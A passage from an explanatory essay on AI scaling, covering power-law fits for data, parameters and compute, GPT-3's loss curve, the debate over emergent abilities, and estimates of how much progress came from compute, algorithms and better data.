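More data also meant more computation in this experiment. The network went through each sample four times, so it got 30 times as much training with 300 million pictures as with 10 million. On a slightly different set of test photographs, the score with all 300 million pictures rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. Some of the apparent effect of data may therefore come from longer training.

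Larger networks made better use of the extra pictures. A network with 152 layers gained about 3 points, while one with 50 layers gained 1.87. An earlier project had found that detection scores levelled off with 100 million pictures, and Sun and colleagues thought its smaller networks were the main reason.

Later experiments gave similar results. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) cites another group that found performance grew logarithmically with the number of pictures from Instagram. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a network trained on nearly 3 billion pictures did better than one trained on the 300 million, even before training had gone once through the smaller collection. So the larger collection must have helped in some way other than by reducing repetition.

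### Straight lines on logarithmic paper

A power law describes this kind of gradual improvement more precisely. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used this one:

ε = *α* × *m*^*β*

Here ε is the error on new examples, *m* is the number of training examples, *α* is a constant that depends on the task and the design of the network, and *β* is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls as *m* grows. Taking logarithms gives log ε = log *α* + *β* log *m*, so the results lie on a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

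The researchers, who worked at the Chinese company Baidu, trained networks on samples of very different sizes and looked for the best network for each sample. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. From their exponents one can work out what more data would do:

| Task | *β* | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images (first guess) | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
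| Recognizing speech | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |

For the last two tasks, "error" means loss. Ten times the data halves the error in image recognition, but halving the loss in word prediction would take more text than anyone could collect. Most theories had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured exponents were so much closer to zero.

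They found it curious that Sun and colleagues had reported logarithmic growth rather than a power law. Over a short range, the two are hard to tell apart. With an exponent of −0.1, for example, two tenfold increases in data reduce an error of 100 first to 79 and then to 63. In a noisy experiment, these drops of 21 and 16 could look like the equal steps of logarithmic growth.

Hestness and colleagues also found that their image networks did no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories when trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category. This is better evidence for a threshold than scene completion is, because the lack of improvement also showed in the loss, which measures even small improvements in probability. But the threshold came at the very beginning of the curve. After it, more data brought steady gains that followed a power law.

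### The formulas for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effects of size, data and compute separately. They worked mainly at OpenAI and trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. Each formula applies when only one of the three is in short supply:

| What is in short supply | Formula | Fall in loss from doubling it |
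|---|---|---|
| Parameters | *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 5% |
| Data | *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 6% |
| Compute | *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 3% |

*L* is the average loss per token. *N* is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the researchers split it in the best way between a larger model and more training. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations. The large constants depend on how the model splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

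The loss is in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use the logarithm to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The shape of the network made little difference. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The number of parameters mattered much more, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They advised researchers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. But larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach the same loss.

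Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that adds the effects together:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. As before, *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and tokens. The constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

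*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits this formula to a collection of web text and finds *E* ≈ 1.87, *A* ≈ 521, *B* ≈ 1,488 and *α* = *β* ≈ 0.353. These values give the following losses for a model with GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and for the best way to use the same compute:

| | GPT-3's choice | Best choice by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion |
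| Tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Floor | 1.869 | 1.869 |
| Extra loss from too few parameters | 0.056 | 0.087 |
| Extra loss from too little text | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Total loss | 2.059 | 2.043 |

By this calculation, GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and about 20 tokens per parameter would have been better. This supports the people who had bet on data more strongly than Kaplan's advice did, although the best split between parameters and training text still calls for a very large network. The smaller model's loss would be less than 1% lower, but it would also cost much less to run.

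### GPT-3's curve and a mistake about units

Brown, Mann and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to see whether the trend would continue (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They trained eight models of nearly the same design as GPT-2, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest has 96 layers, with 12,288 units in the main channel that connects them. A rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues estimates its parameter count as 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion.

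About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web. Brown and colleagues cut this crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better text and removing near-duplicates. They also sampled better sources more often, so the model was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered crawl.

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3 that makes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. This agrees with the figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Branwen uses the following curve for the GPT-3 models:

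*L* = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

*L* is the loss in nats per token and *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, *C* is 3,640, so the loss is 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or about 1.73. Using 1,000 times more compute multiplies the loss by 1,000^−0.048, or 0.718, which lowers it to about 1.24.

Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two numbers are in different units. The 3.3 comes from a graph in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which shows a perplexity of about 10. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so this loss is in bits, whereas GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, which matches the result of Kaplan's formula for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss therefore fell by about 25%, not 50%, and even this is approximate because the two models were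 tested on different text. Perplexity fell by more, from about 10 to about 5.7.

The correction makes Branwen's argument a little stronger. Branwen asked what another fall of about 30% in the loss might bring if halving it had already brought so many new abilities. In fact, a fall of about 25% had brought them, so the next thousandfold increase would reduce the loss by slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had.

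But the curve may not hold that far. It has no floor, so it predicts that the loss will eventually approach zero, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas for data and compute contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7 nats. They expected the formulas to fail by that point, and Branwen's extrapolation goes well past it, to 3.6 million petaflop/s-days.

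The formula with a floor predicts a much smaller change. With the constants for web text, the loss of the best model falls only from 2.04 to 1.92 when compute grows a thousandfold, a drop of 6% instead of 28%. The losses from the two formulas are for different text, so only the percentages are comparable. Yet the part above the floor shrinks by 70%, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the better measure of ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as descriptions of a limited range, since their slopes can differ between ranges.

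### Learning a task from the prompt

People use language models for their abilities rather than their loss, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide large changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

GPT-3's best-known new ability was learning a task from examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues might show it "lyinevitab = inevitably" and up to 99 similar pairs, then give it another word with its letters rotated. The model's weights do not change, but the examples make the right answer more likely. The table shows how often GPT-3 was right:

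| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversing a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Answering WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Answering TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

Examples helped less with TriviaQA, probably because the questions were already in a familiar form, and far more with the first two word puzzles. Brown and colleagues thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, so the model seemed to be learning from the prompt. They left open whether it generally learns new tasks or mostly recognizes ones from its training.

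*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that larger models and more data had been enough to produce it.

The smaller GPT-3 models show a less abrupt change. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose steadily with size, and they rose faster when the prompt included examples. In a test of guessing the last word of a passage, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised the largest model's by 10%. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of this ability to learn from examples in the prompt, though GPT-3 could use it for far more.

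In another test, people tried to tell news articles written by the models from articles written by humans. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, around 60% for most of the middle sizes and 52% for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew, and there was no single size at which the articles became convincing.

In arithmetic, by contrast, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit problems and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. It also made mistakes like forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. This is roughly what Branwen's account of memorizing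 and general rules would predict.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In a typical case, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

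Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

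| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 75% accuracy on each step of a problem has halved its mistakes, but its score can still be close to zero if the test only counts long answers with every step correct. Further improvement then looks like a sudden breakthrough. Small tests make this worse, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, and so seeming to lack the ability.

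Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model gets no credit for giving the right option a higher probability until that option is the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large set of tests came from either multiple-choice scoring or scoring that required an exact match. When they rescored arithmetic by how much of each answer was right, the models improved much more smoothly. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using strict enough scoring.

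All-or-nothing scoring explains part of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. If an answer counts only when all three of its digits are correct, and mistakes are independent, a score of 80% means about 93% accuracy per digit, and a score below 10% means less than 46%. So the score rose at least eightfold while accuracy per digit roughly doubled. The calculation is crude, because one failure to carry can spoil several digits and the model does not always treat digits as separate tokens. Even so, doubling the accuracy per digit is a large improvement, so the scoring cannot account for the whole jump.

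The choice of models also made the jump look sharper. Each of the smaller GPT-3 models is about two to three times as large as the one before it, but the largest is more than 13 times as large as the second largest. Brown and colleagues had no model with, say, 40 billion parameters, just as Hays and Efros had reported no result for 100,000 photographs. Even a steady rise over such a gap would have looked like a jump.

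Schaeffer's argument is compatible with the abilities being real. Somebody who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little from an answer that is 90% right, so a score that counts only fully correct answers can be the one that matters. If engineers gradually improve a calculator from getting half the digits wrong to getting nearly all of them right, it can still do a job at the end that it couldn't do at the start.

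Scoring does not explain all the jumps. The loss of Hestness's image networks did not improve until they had enough pictures. Kaplan and colleagues found a bump in their otherwise smooth curve where the best model changed from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer models out of the fit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that gave credit for partial improvement.

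The evidence suggests that models usually improve gradually with scale, though there are some real thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a steep curve alone does not prove a sudden change inside the model. But scale can bring more than better scores, because enough small improvements can take a model from useless to reliable.

### Can anyone forecast a jump?

If the underlying improvement is smooth, researchers should be able to predict a new ability before it appears. Suppose small models get each token of a ten-token answer right 75% of the time, and experiments show that every tenfold increase in compute halves the mistakes. The whole answer will be right 6% of the time at first, 26% after one such increase, 52% after two, and 73% after three. Someone who knew only the initial score would have no reason to expect this rise.

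The forecast works only if researchers know which smaller skill to measure and how it will improve. The choice of skill is fairly obvious for arithmetic, but much harder for an ability that nobody has thought of testing, as was once the case with learning from the prompt.

Charlie Snell and colleagues took a different approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. They measured how that size changed with the amount of extra training, and used the trend to estimate when larger models would gain the ability without it. In some cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is useful for planning the next model but far short of a thousandfold increase.

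*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely.

A model that fails at a task is not always too small, because chance can also affect what it learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting weights. On some tasks, certain runs learned the skill and others did not, with few results in between. The proportion of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew, but a single run at each size could show a sudden jump. Hestness and colleagues had reported a related problem in 2017, when badly chosen training settings left networks guessing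 even though they had enough data to learn.

Even the loss is harder to forecast than the straight lines suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on training runs with more compute than those used to fit it. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. The formula's main purpose is to help choose between a larger model and more text, and it may still be good enough for that.

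Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasting general progress. They write that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, although simple ones sometimes fail. They recommend a newer method called benchmark stitching, which combines results from different models and tests so that researchers can follow progress even after models reach the top score on older tests. A combined measure is likely to rise more smoothly than the score on any one test, because sudden gains on different tasks come at different times. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how capable the next model will be overall, but not to predict which particular task it will suddenly be able to do.

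## How much of the progress came from new ideas?

Scaling laws describe what happens when researchers enlarge a network of a given design. But the designs also changed between AlexNet in 2012 and the models of 2026, so the gains could have come from larger networks, better designs or both. People who thought AI lacked its basic concepts can cite inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, though believers in scale can classify these as engineering.

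The word "breakthrough" is vague enough for both sides to use. Church (2022), in *Emerging trends*, called Google's language model PaLM "an amazing engineering and logistical feat" and a contribution to systems research more than to the study of language. PaLM's builders kept thousands of chips usefully busy, where earlier attempts at that scale had wasted more and more of the hardware's time. This was engineering, but it still required someone to work out how to do it.

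A more useful test is whether the older method would have reached the same result with an affordable amount of extra compute. If so, the invention saved money and perhaps some time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites figures in which the compute used for notable models multiplied by about 4.1 each year. At that rate, a method that needs a tenth of the compute brings a result about 20 months sooner, and one that needs a thousandth brings it almost five years sooner.

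### The transformer

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, language networks were usually recurrent, and many were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network relies on a running summary of the tokens it has processed, while a transformer uses self-attention to get information from those tokens directly. For each token, it scores how relevant every earlier token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens. During training, a transformer can do this for a whole passage at once, whereas a recurrent network must process the tokens one at a time.

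Estimates of how much compute this saves vary widely:

- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network at translation with 61 times less compute.
- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared published results and put the saving at 7.2 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.
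- Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving depends on size. It was 7.9 times for their weakest models and 29 times for better ones. By extrapolation, it would be about 77 times with the compute of 2017 and 352 times with that of 2023.

Growth in compute would match a sevenfold saving in less than a year and a half, and a 61-fold saving in about three years. But Branwen's figures imply that GPT-3 cost about $4.5 million, and forgoing a 352-fold saving would have raised that to $1.6 billion. It is hard to imagine anyone spending that much on an untested language model in 2020. By this test, the transformer was a useful saving for small networks and close to a breakthrough for large ones.

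Extra compute also helps only if the hardware can use it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. The original transformer could in principle handle a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the processors would have done almost no useful work. A 2019 change called MQA made longer texts practical, although it performed slightly worse on texts of the same length. A study that measured only compute and accuracy on short texts would count MQA as a step backwards.

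### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. During training, part of each correction can travel back through this addition without passing through the layer's weights, so it does not fade as corrections did in earlier deep networks. The best-known early example is ResNet, an image network from 2015.

Hernandez and Brown list residual connections among the causes of progress in vision but do not measure their effect separately. ShuffleNet, an image network with residual connections, needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown thought that *sparsity*, the use of fewer links between units, could account for a factor of at least 4.3, since GoogLeNet had reduced compute by that much. As a rough estimate, that leaves a factor of 5.8 for residual connections together with batch normalization, which keeps the values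 inside a network within a steady range during training.

Supplying 5.8 times as much compute is easy, but that figure is for matching a level of accuracy that AlexNet had already reached without residual connections. Extra compute might not help a much deeper network if the corrections never reached its early layers. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, they could not get it to learn at all, although they suspected that choosing the starting weights carefully would have solved this.

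### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Companies train *reasoning models* partly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. The model writes out a long attempt, the program checks the result, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The principle was not new, since trial-and-error learning is much older than GPT-3, but it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts soon produces a success to learn from, but at once in a billion attempts it would almost never produce one. Large-scale pretraining supplied models that succeeded often enough to learn this way.

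Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run. A tenfold increase in compute is affordable, so by the test this gain was engineering. The test may be too harsh here, because an overall figure can hide tasks on which pretraining alone would have needed far more than ten times the compute.

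According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from later stages of training. If this outside analyst's account is right, these large gains did not come from larger pretrained models, though OpenAI was still scaling up the compute it used for reinforcement learning.

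### What AlexNet's accuracy cost in 2019

Instead of judging inventions one by one, researchers have tried to measure all of them together. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, trained image networks from different years until each one matched AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy with five guesses, and counted the calculations:

| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in calculations per pass | Total saving |
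|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as many calculations per pass as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes. By 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

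The figure of 44 is sensitive to choices about training. AlexNet gained only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy in the last third of its training, and stopping before then would have reduced the measured saving to a factor of 30. Using a smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections, often changed the measured savings by a factor of two to four. Some of the progress also came from choosing a suitable network size, since shrinking a ResNet reduced the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1.

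Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 was probably too low as a measure of new ideas, because their method counts only gains made after a network first reached the target, which leaves out AlexNet itself. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a program that learned Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. But the same argument can be made with ever weaker programs as the baseline, and almost any idea saves an astronomical amount of compute compared with a program that tries every possibility.

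### Dividing the credit for language models

Ho and colleagues collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, since they could not retrain them all. The results covered two standard kinds of text. They took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and added the date, so that a model's parameters and training text count for more each year, as if better methods had made them larger. They then fitted the formula to the results to estimate how quickly this effect grew.

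They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval implies a total reduction by a factor of anywhere from about 190 to about 17 million. They extrapolated a 22,000-fold reduction for 2014 to 2023, but their data showed no reduction as large as 10,000-fold.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" used *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, to divide the credit between compute and methods. Suppose a new method alone would improve a score by 1 point, more compute alone would improve it by 3, and both together would improve it by 10. If the method comes first, it gets 1 point and compute gets the other 9. If compute comes first, it gets 3 and the method gets 7. The Shapley values are the averages, 4 for the method and 6 for compute. By this measure,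 growth in compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in language models and better methods for 5–40%.

The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If those with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula could confuse their effects. Parker Whitfill argued that this might have led the study to greatly overestimate the rate of progress. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's later, loosely held guess, which also covers better data and later stages of training, was that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with a likely range from 2 to 50.

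*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, allowing for differences between companies. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used for the top models grew about 5,000 times.

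These pairs of numbers are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows a hundredfold and better methods save a factor of ten, the combined effect is 1,000, or three factors of ten, and the methods supply one of the three. The last column applies this to the studies' own figures:

| Study | Period | Growth in compute | Saving from better methods | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
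| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2018 | 300,000 times | 25 times | 20% |
| Ho and colleagues (language) | 2014–2023 | 1 million times | 22,000 times | 42% |
| Mertens and colleagues (language) | 2022–2025 | 5,000 times | 7.5 times | 19% |

All three rank compute ahead of methods, at least for the largest models. Methods matter much more to someone who wants a cheap model that is good enough. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Even after adjusting for date and company, they found that some models used compute 41 times more efficiently than others. Their data end in March 2025 and so cover little of the growth in reinforcement learning.

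### Ideas that pay only at scale

In a later article, Ho points out that progress by a factor of 10 a year would have made the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out six years earlier. That would be odd, because the two designs are not very different.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing inventions by replacing the modern parts of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gave 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM because the improvements partly overlapped. As with AlexNet, the total effect can't be calculated by simply combining the separate effects.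 Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the total was below 100, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. With a steeper slope, the compute saved by the better design grows with scale, even if nobody invents anything further. To take invented numbers, suppose the loss above the floor falls as *C*^−0.08 for an old design and *C*^−0.10 for a new one, and both have the same loss at one unit of compute. To match the new design at *C* units, the old one needs *C*^1.25 units. That is ten times as much compute at 10,000 units and 100 times as much at 100 million.

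Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the real slopes of the scaling curves to the compute of 2023 and estimated that all the inventions together had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's better balance between parameters and training text for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At very small amounts of compute, all the inventions combined might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

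This makes it hard to say how much progress came from ideas and how much from scale. In the Shapley example, 6 of the 10 points appear only when the method and the compute are both present, and they are split equally by convention. The transformer's large savings also needed both. The transformer would have remained a moderate improvement if compute had stopped growing in 2017, and the later compute would have produced much less progress if nobody had invented the transformer.

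Even the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline model. Many recent transformers are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. A series of ever larger models of this type seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it shows no progress over time against an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient.

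The result gives some support to both forms of the scaling hypothesis. One design that scaled well seems to have mattered more than a long series of small inventions, as the strong form would suggest. But researchers had to find that design, and Gundlach and colleagues think that future gains may depend on finding another. They also point out that such a design might look no better than existing ones in a small experiment, or even worse, so researchers would need a lot of compute to recognize a good idea as well as to benefit from it.

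The main weakness is the extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2023. A small error in the slope becomes a large error over that range. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so LSTMs might have done better with more tuning.

### Better data

Not all of the progress that remains after subtracting the effect of compute comes from better algorithms. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* reports Beren Millidge's argument that the usual name for this remainder, "algorithmic progress", is misleading because much of it comes from better training data. Ho and colleagues had acknowledged that their formula could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

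Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of training recipes and text separately. They took a published language model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

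This result supports using more data, but not quite the raw web text that Halevy and colleagues recommended. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared came from the same crawl of the web, and the later ones did better largely because people had found better ways to select pages from it. One method trains a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. The Pile, a collection that added patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection on these tests, which consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

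Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main benefit was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that do not occur in small ones. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room for more poor-quality data. They could not check either point because their own models were far too small.

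### Old algorithms and new datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a historical case for data in 2016. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Wissner-Gross took six famous advances and counted the years since the publication of the main algorithm and since the main dataset became available:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
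| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms behind them were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that the ideas for many future breakthroughs are already in the literature but still need the right data.

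The six cases come from the "most publicized" advances of the previous 30 years, so they leave out every large dataset that led nowhere. Showing that datasets determine the pace of progress would also require counting how often a new dataset brought no breakthrough within three years. The dates also depend on what counts as the algorithm. GoogLeNet's is 25 years old if it is the convolutional network, but new if it is the team's own arrangement of layers. GPT-3's would be three years old counting from the transformer, or 34 counting from the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Watson's data, by contrast, is dated from the latest update of Wikipedia and Watson's other sources. The list also ignores computing power, which Deep Blue in particular depended on.

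### Does built-in structure still pay?

Sutton advised researchers not to build their own knowledge into programs. A network that predicts the forces between the atoms of a molecule is a good case for an exception. If someone turns the molecule by 90 degrees, the forces turn with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples in many positions, and will learn it only approximately. Designers can instead restrict the network's calculations so that turning the input always turns the output by the same amount, whatever the weights are. This assumption follows from the laws of physics, so later data will not contradict it.

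Convolution's assumption that neighbouring pixels are related is less safe. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives QR codes as a counterexample, because knowing that one square is black does little to help predict the colour of the next. A more flexible design can learn to ignore the distance between pixels where it does not help.

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to find out whether large language models can replace networks with built-in structure. The papers cover nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, molecules and proteins. Language models did well when there were very few examples to learn from, and on some graphs whose points and links had descriptions in words. Rezaee found no evidence that they could replace specialized networks in general:

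- Researchers removed the language model from three well-known programs for predicting time series. The programs that remained were far smaller and did as well or better.
- In another experiment, researchers described the same graph to the same model in different words. Depending on the task, its accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, although the graph had not changed.
- Researchers who had trained protein models only on sequences later added information about the proteins' shapes. Chemists likewise went back to graph-based tools after text-based models lost track of rings and branches in molecules.

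The review is good evidence that describing a structure in words is a poor substitute for building it into the network. It is weaker evidence about scale, because a very large network trained directly on molecules or graphs might learn the structure without having it built in. TabPFN, a program for tables, is some evidence for this. It performs well mainly because it was trained on a huge number of artificial tables, rather than because of a specialized design, and in some settings it competes with well-tuned graph networks. The review is also limited because Rezaee selected the papers alone, and a second rater agreed with the selection only moderately.

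### What the laboratories said in 2026

The companies know more than outside researchers about where their gains come from, but they publish little of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the research, but people were still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that Google credited more compute and organizational investment for the model's unusually high score on the company's internal index of ability. Neither is a new idea about intelligence, though a better organization may well produce more ideas.

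In August, analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. According to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026), by the end of November the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

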